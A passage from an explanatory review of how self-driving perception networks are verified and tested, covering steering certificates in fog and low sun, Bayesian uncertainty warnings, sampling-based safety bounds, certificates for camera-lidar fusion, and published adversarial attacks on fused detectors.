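| Arterial, trained on all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The verdict matched the drive in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the network trained on all conditions drove safely on the arterial in fog and at night, but the researchers could not certify it. A drive applies the same strength of fog or darkness to the whole road, and no single strength took the average outside the tolerance. The certificate also has to cover strengths that change from one pose to the next. When the researchers chose the strength at each of the 133 poses to push the steering in the same direction,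 the average reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are counterexamples, so no sound verifier could have certified either case, however tight its bounds.

Real fog is patchy, but it is unlikely to vary in exactly the way that does the most harm. A developer might reasonably decide that the set is too demanding and require the fog's strength to change gradually along the road.

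The network trained on clear images had larger average steering errors at partial strength than at full strength. On the arterial in full fog, its error was 0.69 times the tolerance, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it, but at s = 0.41 the error was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the verifier found a failure that lay between the test cases.

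### How much the steering verdicts establish

That conclusion doesn't explain why the car left its lane on every lap in fog and low sun. Those laps used the full-strength conditions (s = 1), where the average error was within the tolerance, so an error at s = 0.41 can't have caused the failures. In these two cases, the verifier's verdict was right, but the criterion didn't cover the failure that happened.

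Averaging over the whole road may be part of the reason. The poses are 1.6 seconds apart. If the steering were wrong by five times the tolerance at two neighbouring poses, the car could easily leave its lane, but the average over 133 poses would rise by less than 0.08 of the tolerance. A leftward error in one bend can also cancel a rightward error in another, even though the car has already left the road.

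The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of its lane. On the arterial, the car drifted by up to 1.37 feet under the same network in clear conditions, which left as little as 0.82 feet of the 2.19-foot margin for drift caused by fog. Once the car drifts, the camera also views the road from positions that the stored images don't cover. For these reasons, a certificate in this study doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

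The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used the same drives to choose the reaction horizon and to test the verdicts. They set the horizon at 1.85 seconds by looking at the steering error at which cars began to leave their lane. However, every highway verdict would stay the same across a range of horizons in which the longest is 1.7 times the shortest, so the match doesn't depend on a precise choice. The arterial is a fairer test because the researchers kept the same horizon there. The verdict matched the drive in four of its six cases, including the two in which the criterion missed the failure at full strength.

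The result for fog at s = 0.41 is also very close to the limit. The tolerance depends on the square of the reaction horizon, so reducing the horizon from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the error back within tolerance. The low-sun result, at 1.87 times the tolerance, is much less sensitive to such changes.

It is also doubtful whether the blended images resemble real intermediate conditions. In the standard formula for fog, the effect of halving the density depends on how far away an object is. If full fog lets through 81% of the light from a nearby object, fog of half the density lets through 90%, so it produces 53% of the full change. For a distant object, the figures might be 1% and 10%, so the thinner fog produces 91% of the full change. A blend applies the same percentage to both objects, so no value of s reproduces the thinner fog. For low sun, the full-strength image shows the whole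 road in shadow. Earlier in the evening, the edge of the shadow would lie partway across the road, but a blend darkens the whole road evenly and shows no edge.

The researchers did not drive in any of the intermediate conditions, and they describe doing so as future work. Rendering fog at several densities and driving through it would show whether the predicted failures occur.

They also argue that no test programme could match the coverage of their bounds, since ten strengths at each of 133 poses give 10¹³³ combinations. But the steering change at each pose depends only on the strength at that pose. A tester could therefore run the network on ten blends per pose, 1,330 images in all, and add up the worst results to get nearly the same answer without any driving. Unlike this test, the verifier also covers the strengths between the ten samples. That matters more when several quantities vary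 at once, because the number of samples needed then grows quickly.

The approach will be harder to apply to more realistic systems. The networks are small and only steer at a constant speed. The tolerance also shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 miles per hour, with the same reaction horizon, it would fall from 0.0120 to about 0.0013, or less than a tenth of a degree.

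## Unfamiliar weather and roads: uncertainty estimates and statistical guarantees

A certificate for fog or darkness covers a set of images that someone has to define, using a formula or a pair of matching pictures. Many road conditions can't be defined this way. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave rain out of their steering study, even though they used a simulator. Nobody can write a formula for every roundabout missing from a network's training data, or for every animal that might be on a country lane.

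In these cases, developers can still measure how uncertain the network is while the car is driving, so that the car can slow down or ask for help. They can also simulate many whole drives in advance and count how often the car stays safe. Both approaches work with networks and conditions that a verifier can't handle, but neither proves anything about every possible image.

### Networks with uncertain weights

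An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight, but many other sets of weights would usually fit the training images about equally well. They give similar answers on familiar images but may give very different ones on an unfamiliar road.

A Bayesian neural network makes use of these differences by assigning a probability to every possible set of weights. The probabilities before training are the prior. Bayes' rule combines them with the training data D to give the posterior:

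p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Here w is a set of weights, p(w) is its prior probability, and p(D | w) measures how well those weights fit the data D. To process an image, the software draws several sets of weights from the posterior and runs the network once with each. If the outputs differ widely, the prediction is uncertain.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers approximate it. One of the simplest methods is Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal developed with Zoubin Ghahramani. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network, and the runs serve as samples from an approximate posterior.

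The next step is to turn a collection of answers into one number. Suppose the network chooses between several steering angles, and pₜ is the list of probabilities it gives them on run t. The entropy of such a list is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum is over the angles c. Entropy is zero when one angle has all the probability, and highest when all angles are equally likely. The mutual information is then

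I = H(average of the pₜ) − average of the H(pₜ)

For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half the runs give left a probability of 100% and the other half give right 100%, the averaged probabilities are 50% each, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Each run has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If every run instead gives 50% to each side, the average and the individual runs all have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.

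Mutual information therefore measures disagreement between sets of weights, which more training data could settle. It ignores ambiguity that they all agree on.

### Warnings before simulated crashes

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues tested whether such measures could warn of a crash. They trained two versions of the lane-keeping network PilotNet in a Udacity simulator. One predicted the steering angle as a single number, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. The car drove at about 15 miles per hour. The researchers ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout on. An ordinary desktop computer could process six images a second this way.

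They labelled 200 images by hand, counting an image as unsafe if the car would leave the road by continuing in the predicted direction for roughly three seconds. They then calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance level is 0.5 and the maximum is 1. Mutual information scored 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the spread of the predicted angles in the other network.

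The researchers then recorded drives that ended in a crash. In the first five, mutual information peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before impact. This is weak evidence that it predicts crashes, because any fluctuating signal peaks somewhere in a window of several seconds. A fixed threshold is a better test. Mutual information exceeded a threshold of 0.501 three seconds before impact in 73% of crashes, but also in 28% of cases where the car kept driving normally.

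A 28% false alarm rate is far too high for a car that brakes at every warning. At six images a second, that is about 100 false alarms per minute of normal driving. The researchers also chose the threshold and the three-second interval using the same recordings, so the results on new drives could be worse.

Three seconds may not be enough at higher speeds either. If the car starts braking after one second and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 10 metres to stop from 15 miles per hour, which is less than the 20 metres it would travel in three seconds without braking. From 60 miles per hour, it needs about 87 metres to stop but would travel only 80 in three seconds. The researchers planned to test other speeds in later work.

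### Estimating the safety of whole drives

In a 2019 follow-up, Michelmore and colleagues added a way to estimate how safely the car drives overall. They defined two measures. Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays within a safe region throughout a drive:

η₁ = P(the car is in the safe region at every moment from 0 to T)

This measure covers the closed loop, and developers would estimate it before putting the car on the road.

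Real-time decision confidence applies to one image during a drive. Let π(o) be the steering command that the controller chooses for image o, and let f_w(o) be the command from a network whose weights w come from the posterior. Then

η₂ = P(|f_w(o) − π(o)| ≤ ε)

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets. In the obstacle example, half the sampled networks might steer left and half right. Their average would send the car straight into the obstacle, but η₂ for that command would be close to zero, which reveals the problem.

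The researchers estimate both probabilities by sampling. A simulated drive either stays safe or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin, and the estimate of η₁ is the share of drives that stayed safe. A standard result called a Chernoff bound gives the number of drives needed. If

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

then the estimate is wrong by more than θ with a probability of at most γ. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, ln(2/γ) is about 3.689 and 2θ² is 0.005, so n must be greater than 737.8. A developer therefore needs 738 drives.

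The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, a big advantage over the verifiers described earlier. It also gives the number of drives in advance, so a developer can run them all in parallel. The results below use a margin θ of 0.05, but the researchers don't state γ.

The same bound applies to η₂, with sampled weights in place of drives. With 128 samples per image, as in the 2018 study, the margin would be about 0.12 at γ = 0.05. But even a very accurate estimate of η₂ doesn't show that the steering is right, because η₂ is 1 even if every likely set of weights would steer the car off the road.

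### An obstacle and a roundabout

The researchers tested these measures in the CARLA simulator, with three approximations of the posterior:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the space of possible weights by simulating motion through it, and collects samples along the way. It makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior and approaches the true one if it runs for long enough.
- Variational inference assumes a simple shape, in this case a bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to fit the posterior as closely as possible.
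- Monte Carlo dropout works as described above.

All the controllers were modified versions of PilotNet that received greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels. Only the final layers were Bayesian. The earlier layers, which extract features such as edges, had fixed weights. This saves computation, but it may make some unfamiliar scenes harder to detect. If the fixed layers turn a strange scene into ordinary-looking features, the sampled networks may produce similar outputs, which would suggest low uncertainty.

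In one scenario, a stationary vehicle blocked the road 40 metres ahead. The researchers first let the car drive without any warning system and recorded how its uncertainty changed as it approached the obstacle. They used these runs to set three thresholds.

| Uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|
| η₂ of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| η₂ between 0.6 and 0.7 | Slow down and alert the operator |
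| η₂ below 0.6 | Brake and ask the operator to take over |

In unfamiliar conditions, the controller based on variational inference had a safety of 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them. In the training conditions, its safety with the warnings was 1.00, and it never stopped to ask for help, so it wasn't achieving safety by braking all the time. All three safety figures have a margin of 0.05.

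The improvement is large, but it depends on thresholds that the researchers chose by watching the car approach the same kind of obstacle. The experiment doesn't show how well these thresholds would work for a cyclist or a fallen tree. About one in ten approaches still ended in a collision.

In the other scenario, the controllers learned from CARLA's autopilot, in clear weather at noon, to enter a roundabout and take the first exit. The researchers then changed the weather and counted a drive as unsafe if the car crossed a boundary on either side of its path.

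Across all weathers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a safety of 0.766 and variational inference 0.91 (both ±0.05). The main problem with variational inference was that the car veered into the centre lane. Monte Carlo dropout had a safety of 0.87 before the researchers included rain and 0.58 (±0.05) afterwards. They give no margin for the 0.87 figure.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made the fewest assumptions about the posterior but didn't drive best. It produced a wide spread of steering commands, which can be useful for warnings but also took more cars over the boundary. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, so a developer who tested only in clear weather would have chosen it, but it had the lowest overall score once rain was included.

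The researchers suggest using such results to decide where more training data is needed. They expect dropout to score perfectly again after training in all weathers, but they didn't test this.

### Why sampling cannot establish very rare failures

A margin of 0.05 is much too wide for a safety claim about a car on public roads. A controller with an estimated safety of 1.00 could still fail in one drive out of 20. The number of drives required grows with 1/θ², so reducing the margin to θ = 0.001, with γ still at 0.05, requires about 1.84 million drives.

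Kwiatkowska gives the example of a claim that the probability of a crash in the next hour is less than 0.001. Testing this claim with 1.84 million hour-long drives would amount to 210 years of simulated driving. Even if none of the drives ended in a crash, the bound would only just support the claim.

The Chernoff bound requires more drives than necessary here, because it has to hold whatever the true probability is. A developer who expects no failures can use fewer. If each drive fails with probability p, the chance of n safe drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% after 2,995 drives, so that many safe drives in a row would support the claim that p is below 0.001 with 95% confidence.

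Even this more efficient calculation is impractical for very rare events. To show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about 3 million hours, or 342 years, of driving without a crash. A crash would increase the hours required. If a software update changed the car's behaviour, the earlier drives would no longer count as samples of the new system.

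More computing power could make such numbers feasible in a simulator, but the guarantee would still apply only to the distribution that the drives came from. The researchers assume that they can sample drives from a fixed probability distribution, which in practice they create by choosing the road, the starting position, the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles. Conformal bounds, which use past errors to limit future ones, depend on a similar assumption.

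The dropout results show how much the choice matters. Even if the car failed every time it rained, rain must have made up at least about a third of the drives for its safety to fall from 0.87 to 0.58. If it did always fail in rain, the same controller would have an overall safety of 0.78 in a place where it rains during only 10% of drives, and its safety might be close to 0.87 in a desert.

The simulator may also be wrong. If its rain looks different from real rain to a camera, or its tyres grip wet roads better than real tyres do, even a billion simulated drives would give a precise estimate only of how the car performs in the simulator, not on real roads.

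### Proving a lower limit instead of sampling

For a Bayesian neural network, a calculation can sometimes replace the simulated drives. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues computed lower limits on the probability that a simulated robot reaches a goal without entering an unsafe area. This Oxford work was part of Kwiatkowska's European project, FUN2MODEL.

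Their method divides the robot's possible states, such as its positions and speeds, into small cells and works backwards from the last time step. A cell inside the goal has a value of 1. If the robot moves from another cell into the goal at the next step with a probability of at least 0.95, that cell has a value of 0.95. If it moves from a third cell into cells with values of at least 0.95 with a probability of at least 0.9, the third cell has a value of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Bound propagation supplies these probabilities, and it has to cover every state in a cell and many sets of weights together.

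In one task, a simple car had to steer around a series of triangular obstacles. It reached the goal in all 100 simulated runs, while the proven lower limit on its probability of doing so was 0.786. Training the controller to increase this limit raised it to 0.855. For a simulated hovercraft, the same approach raised the limit from 0.668 to 0.971. Some limits remained very loose. In another task, the limit was zero for starting points directly behind an obstacle, even though simulated robots reached the goal from there.

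Unlike the Bayesian networks in the driving experiments, the one in this study predicts how the robot will move. The controller receives the robot's state directly instead of a camera image, so the guarantee applies to the learned model of the robot and does not cover perception.

### Recognising and adapting to new roads

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used uncertainty to choose a safer path as well as to raise an alarm. The lead researchers were at Oxford, and their co-authors included Gal and a group at the University of California, Berkeley.

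They trained an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network estimates how likely an expert driver is to follow a given path in the current scene. The path's score is the logarithm of this probability, and the variance of that score across the ensemble shows how much the networks disagree.

In the more cautious version of their method, the planner takes the lowest score that any network gives each path, then picks the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose one network scores swerving left at −1, swerving right at −9 and slowing down at −3, while another gives −9, −1 and −3. With either network alone, the planner would swerve, left with the first and right with the second. With both, the lowest scores are −9, −9 and −3, so the planner slows down. A less cautious version averages the scores.

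The researchers trained the method in one CARLA town and tested it in places with features that the town lacked. The cautious version succeeded in 87% of drives on unusual turns and 87.5% on hills, compared with 74% and 70% for an earlier method that used a single network. Averaging did even better on hills, at 97.5%.

Roundabouts were much harder. The cautious version succeeded in 42% of drives, the best result of any method, compared with 20% for the single network. Two of the older methods had completed almost every drive in CARLA's standard test, which uses a second town with similar roads. A high score on that test is evidently a poor guide to performance on roads with a different layout.

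For each method, the researchers also examined the uncertainty four seconds before impact in 50 crashes. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning sign, but the score from a single network was not, because a network can assign a high probability to a disastrous path.

When the outputs of the ensemble's networks differ too much, the car can request an expert driver and then update its networks with the new example. Success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of examples. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which can take over instantly, but a human driver might need several seconds to notice the request and understand the situation. Filos and colleagues also warn that the networks may forget what they learned earlier and that the approach needs many examples.

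### Whether uncertainty rises when the network is wrong

All of these warning systems depend on the network being more uncertain when it makes a mistake. This often happens, but the mathematics does not guarantee it. Mutual information is zero whenever all the sampled networks give the same probabilities, even if they are all wrong. Networks trained on the same images may well make the same mistakes.

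The Oxford project Sense-Assess-eXplain provides some of the best evidence on this question from real roads. Its researchers drove a Jaguar Land Rover fitted with cameras, lidar, radar and microphones. Gadd and colleagues planned to drive it on motorways, country lanes, mud paths and cobbled streets. According to the University of York, the project also included a study of explanations, in which an expert driver in a city described their thoughts aloud.

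In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024), Williams, De Martini and colleagues measured how well segmentation networks can detect their own errors. For the test, they labelled every pixel in more than 700 of the project's images from London, the New Forest (a rural area in southern England) and the Scottish Highlands.

A network trained only on the Cityscapes street scenes labelled 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest and 39.4% in Scotland. Some of the errors arose because Cityscapes has no labels for things such as horses, lochs and gravel roads, so any label the network gave them counted as wrong. One image showed a horse standing in the road. A network with no label for horses can't identify it correctly, but it can still mark those pixels as uncertain.

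The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong pixels. The two training sets are Cityscapes and Berkeley DeepDrive, a large American collection of driving images.

| Uncertainty measure | Training set | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, ensemble of 10 | Cityscapes | 0.554 | 0.629 | 0.527 |
| Mutual information, dropout | Cityscapes | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
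| Williams and colleagues' method | Cityscapes | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of 10 | Berkeley DeepDrive | 0.761 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| Mutual information, dropout | Berkeley DeepDrive | 0.808 | 0.816 | 0.739 |
| Williams and colleagues' method | Berkeley DeepDrive | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.855 |

When the ensemble was trained on Cityscapes, its mutual information was barely better than chance at distinguishing correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones in Scotland. This is a serious failure, since Scotland was also where the Cityscapes-trained network made the most mistakes. With training on Berkeley DeepDrive, the same measure scored 0.861 there, so an uncertainty measure that works well with one training set can be almost useless with another. The American images are probably more varied, which may have helped the networks recognise what was unusual.

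Williams and colleagues' method was more consistent. It uses unlabelled images from the new area, which are easy to collect because nobody has to mark each pixel. During training, the software makes two versions of each image by cropping it and changing its colours, and the network labels both. If a pixel gets the same label in both versions, the software treats that label as probably correct.

The network also learns a typical set of features for each class, called a prototype. It counts a pixel as certain if the pixel's features are within a threshold distance γ of any prototype. This γ is different from the one in the Chernoff bound. The software sets the threshold so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of consistent ones. Training then makes the certain pixels more consistent, which separates them further from the uncertain ones. Once trained, the network needs only one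 run per image, whereas dropout and ensembles need several.

The results for the New Forest and Scotland come from a version that first trained on unlabelled London images. This training mattered most in Scotland, where the version trained on Cityscapes without the London images scored only 0.776.

Even this method makes many errors. At the best threshold for Scotland, 43.1% of pixels were right and marked as certain, and another 35.0% were wrong but marked as uncertain. The remaining 21.9% were either wrong but marked as certain, which is dangerous, or right but marked as uncertain, which would make a car too cautious. The researchers argue that errors marked as certain usually matter more, although later software can filter some of them out.

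The method also requires images from the area where the car will drive. That is reasonable for a company expanding into a new region, but it means the area is no longer entirely unfamiliar. When a car comes across a flooded road for the first time, no such images have been collected. The three test areas differ mainly in their scenery, so the results provide less evidence about heavy rain or snow.

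### Mud, sun and rain on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested the effect of bad visibility on a full-size vehicle. They worked in Munich, independently of the Oxford groups. Their car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 kilometres per hour on a 450-metre public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings.

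The study covered 72 artificial changes to camera images and lidar point clouds, such as blur, noise and simulated snow. The researchers first applied these changes to recordings and measured how much the output changed. They then used the changes that ran fast enough to alter the live sensor data while the car drove itself. The camera system was a steering network similar to PilotNet.

Errors on the recordings were a poor guide to driving failures on the street, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. A frosted-glass effect caused a small average steering error on the recordings, but the car oversteered and failed at the effect's three highest strengths. Simulated raindrops caused an average error more than three times as large, but the car completed its route even with the raindrops at full strength.

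The lidar system, which found objects by grouping nearby points without a neural network, showed a similar mismatch. One kind of random noise left more than 96% of its detections intact, but the car failed at every noise strength. Thinning out the point cloud left only 74% of detections, and the car still completed the route at the highest strength. The researchers noticed that parked vehicles sometimes vanished briefly from the system's output. They think even a short gap may be enough to cause a collision.

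They also drove the camera system in natural conditions, with three runs in each. It completed all three runs in normal conditions and one on a wet road, but failed every run with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or glare from the sun. Simulated raindrops had caused no failures, though on a shorter route. The difference suggests that an artificial effect can make a system look safer than it is.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the network with one artificially altered copy of each training image. The new version completed all 12 runs in the four difficult conditions, even though many of the alterations looked nothing like mud or glare. It appears that a wide variety of training images can help more than a precise imitation of the weather.

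The study didn't measure the network's uncertainty, so it can't show whether a warning would have come before the failures. The number of runs is also small. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The network had trained on 150 drives along the same street, so the tests covered unfamiliar weather but not an unfamiliar road.

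## What happens to a guarantee when sensors are combined

In Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests, the car that failed with mud on its windscreen was steering by camera alone. Many self-driving vehicles also carry lidar or radar, partly so that one sensor can make up for another's failure. Nearly all the certificates described so far cover one network that uses one sensor. Whether they extend to a system with several sensors depends on how the software combines the data.

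*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes between early and late fusion. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for example by working out which pixel of the camera image each lidar point falls on. In late fusion, separate software for each sensor makes a decision, such as drawing a box around a pedestrian, and a further step compares the decisions. According to *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), most recent research takes an intermediate approach. Some layers of a network turn the image into features, others do the same for the point cloud, and later layers learn how to combine the two sets of features.

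### A car that brakes if either sensor reports an obstacle

Late fusion is the easiest to analyse. Suppose a car brakes whenever its camera network or its lidar network reports an obstacle ahead. Let C(x) be 1 if the camera network reports an obstacle in image x, and 0 if it doesn't. Let L(p) be the same for the lidar network and point cloud p. The braking signal is then

B(x, p) = max(C(x), L(p))

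Suppose there is an obstacle, and a verifier has proved that C(x′) = 1 for every image x′ in a perturbation set S. Then B is also 1 for every image in S, whatever the lidar network returns, so the car would brake even if an attacker controlled all the lidar data. One certificate is therefore enough to protect against a missed obstacle, as long as the real image lies in S.

To protect against false braking, the developer needs a certificate for each network, because on an empty road B is 0 only if both networks return 0. If only the camera network has a certificate, a false detection by the lidar network can still stop the car.

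If the car brakes only when both networks agree, these requirements are reversed. One certificate is enough to rule out false braking, but ruling out a missed obstacle takes two. With three sensors and a majority vote, two certificates are enough in both cases, because the two certified networks outvote the third. The chances of error in statistical certificates add up, so two that each hold with 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both are right.

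Braking when either network reports an obstacle also produces more false alarms. If each network wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 frames, and never in the same frame, the car brakes unnecessarily in 1 of every 500. At ten frames a second, that is once every 50 seconds on average. A developer may then require both networks to agree before the car brakes, but a certificate for one network would no longer rule out a missed obstacle.

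### Failures with a common cause

Outside the perturbation set, the car's safety depends on how often each sensor fails and whether the sensors fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera and lidar networks each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss a given obstacle is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each network's failures have a cause that affects both. This cause makes them fail together with a probability of 0.001. The remaining failures, with a probability of about 0.009 for each network, coincide only by chance. The probability that both miss the obstacle is therefore about

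0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

or roughly 1 in 900. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause. A third sensor with the same weakness would barely help, since the probability that all three fail would still be about 1 in 1,000.

Failures can also coincide more often than expected even when no single event disables both sensors. Suppose it rains heavily 5% of the time, and each network misses 10% of obstacles in heavy rain and about 0.5% otherwise. Each still misses about 1 in 100 obstacles overall. Even if their failures are independent in any given weather, both miss the same obstacle about once in 1,900 times, because most failures happen in the rain.

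Heavy rain can impair the camera and lidar together by blurring images and scattering laser pulses. Dirt thrown up by a lorry can cover several sensors at once. A parked van that hides a child from the camera will often also block the lidar, especially if the two sensors are close together. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that weather and lighting often affect a whole scene, while an obstruction may affect only one object in it. A check that each sensor is working normally could therefore pass even though the child is hidden. The networks may also share a gap in their training data, such as a lack of overturned lorries.

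### Why learned fusion needs a joint perturbation set

The guarantee for a car that brakes on either sensor's report relies on the camera network making its own decision. A learned fusion network makes no separate camera decision, because its later layers use data from both sensors.

A simple example shows what can go wrong. Let a measure how much the camera image has changed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the most allowed), and let b measure the same for the point cloud. Suppose the network reports an obstacle when the score

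s = 1.5 − a − b

is above zero. If only the image changes, s never falls below 0.5, so a verifier can certify the network against camera changes. The same is true if only the point cloud changes. But if both change as much as possible, s is −0.5 and the network misses the obstacle. Each certificate is correct, but it assumes that the other sensor's data stays the same. To cover changes to both, the verifier needs a joint perturbation set that contains pairs of images and point clouds.

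*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for randomised smoothing on inputs with a discrete part, such as words, and a continuous part, such as pixel values. A change can stay within the certified limit for each part and still fall outside any joint guarantee. The paper provides a single certificate with one limit on the number of discrete changes and another on the size of the continuous change.

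The experiments covered a safety filter for text and images, and tabular data, but not vehicles. A similar approach might work for driving, because missing lidar points combined with altered pixels would also mix discrete and continuous changes.

Learned fusion can also spread a fault from one sensor to the whole system. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) warns that when one sensor's data is corrupted, the network may use the other's data much less effectively. Some newer designs estimate how reliable each sensor is and rely more on the better one. *SARFusion*, for instance, chooses between camera, lidar and combined processing for each possible object. A learned component makes this choice, so a proof about the detector would have to cover that component too.

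### Certificates for fused networks

The COMMIT method was designed for networks that combine camera and lidar data, though Huang and colleagues at the University of Illinois also applied it to a lidar detector. Its joint perturbation set contains every pair of image and point cloud that the sensors would record as the car ahead turns or moves further away. A single number, the car's angle or its distance, determines both the image and the point cloud.

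The method tests closely spaced positions, 0.1° apart for rotation, and adds random noise to 1,000 copies of the data at each. The smoothed detector returns the median result. To cover the positions in between, Huang and colleagues calculate

k = Φ(−√((Mₓ/σₓ)² + (Mₚ/σₚ)²))

Here Mₓ is the most that the image can differ from the one at the nearest tested position, and σₓ is the level of noise added to the image. Mₚ and σₚ are the same quantities for the point cloud, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If Mₓ/σₓ is 0.3 and Mₚ/σₚ is 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and k is about 31%. The detector's median confidence at any position is then at least as high as the lowest 31st-percentile confidence among the tested positions. If only the image changed, k would be about 38%, which gives a tighter limit.

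Huang and colleagues compared two fused detectors, CLOCs and FocalsConv, with the camera detector MonoCon and the lidar detector SECOND. CLOCs combines candidate boxes from separate camera and lidar networks, while FocalsConv mixes image features into its lidar processing. The table shows the share of the 62 simulated scenes in which each detector was certified to meet the same thresholds as before, 0.8 for confidence and 50% for overlap.

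| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, turns up to 20° | Overlap, turns up to 20° | Confidence, 10 to 15 metres away | Overlap, 10 to 15 metres away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 69.4% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion improves certified robustness, but the results depend heavily on the design. For turns of up to 20°, the lidar detector beats both fused detectors on overlap. FocalsConv, one of the fused detectors, has perfect confidence in that range but no certified overlap. In tests, its overlap fell below 50% at some angle in every scene, so loose bounds don't explain the result.

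A planner needs a box that is both confident and well placed. CLOCs is the only one of the four that could satisfy both conditions in any scene. The published percentages imply it does so in between 19% and 50% of scenes for turns of up to 20°. That is an advantage for fusion, though the images were only 64 by 87 pixels. The perturbation set also assumes both sensors work properly and observe the same position at the same moment. It doesn't include rain, dirt or a misaligned camera.

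*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different joint set, in which an attacker can change a limited number of elements from each sensor in any way. One test used a network that finds the road from a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The method repeatedly picks 9,000 random pixels from the colour image and 1,000 from the depth image, runs the network on those alone, and labels each pixel by vote.

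If few pixels have changed, most of these random selections contain none of them. Let ρ be the share of selections with no changed pixels. Apart from tiny rounding terms, a label is safe if its share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2(1 − ρ). With ten changed pixels in each image, ρ is about 0.81, so the winner must lead by 39 percentage points. With 32 in each, ρ falls just below 0.5, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. At these settings, the guarantee cannot cover a splash of mud that hides thousands of pixels.

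MMCert still did better than an existing method that treats all the data as one input. In a test on recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of samples when an attacker could change eight video frames and eight audio frames, while the existing method guaranteed none. But when Delattre and colleagues tried random selection of this kind on cases where text and image are unsafe only in combination, it certified none.

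### Attacks on fused detectors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that fusion is a defence only if attackers can't deceive every sensor at once. They designed an object to evade both camera and lidar perception, then 3D-printed it and recorded it with real sensors. Khan and colleagues simulated the opposite attack, which uses an infrared laser and false lidar signals to make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there. Such an attack could cause needless braking even in a car that brakes only when its sensors agree. They also found that few of the studies they reviewed examined fusion.

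Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, measured how well one object could hide many different cars. They added a computer-generated object to car roofs in both the images and the point clouds of the KITTI recordings, then used software to adjust its shape and colours to make the cars harder to detect.

In one of the two detectors, Frustum-PointNet, a camera network marks regions that may contain a car, and a lidar network searches only those regions. As with a car that brakes only when both sensors agree, a certificate for the lidar stage is no help if the camera stage misses the car. The attack made this detector miss 55.6% of the cars it had previously detected, compared with 24.4% for a plain grey sphere placed on the roof as a control.

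The other detector, EPNet, uses learned fusion. It lost 5.5% of cars to the sphere and 63.2% to the attack. Optimising the object's colours alone raised the loss to 48.6%. Optimising its shape alone raised the loss only to 5.9%, but combining the new shape with the new colours added nearly 15 percentage points to the loss from colour alone. Separate tests of shape and colour would not have revealed this interaction. The shape also affects the camera image, so the lidar data may not account for all of the increase.

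These figures somewhat overstate how many cars disappeared, because the researchers counted a car as lost unless the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 70%. The detector might still have noticed some of those cars. The researchers also added the object digitally, which is easier than making a physical one work on a road.

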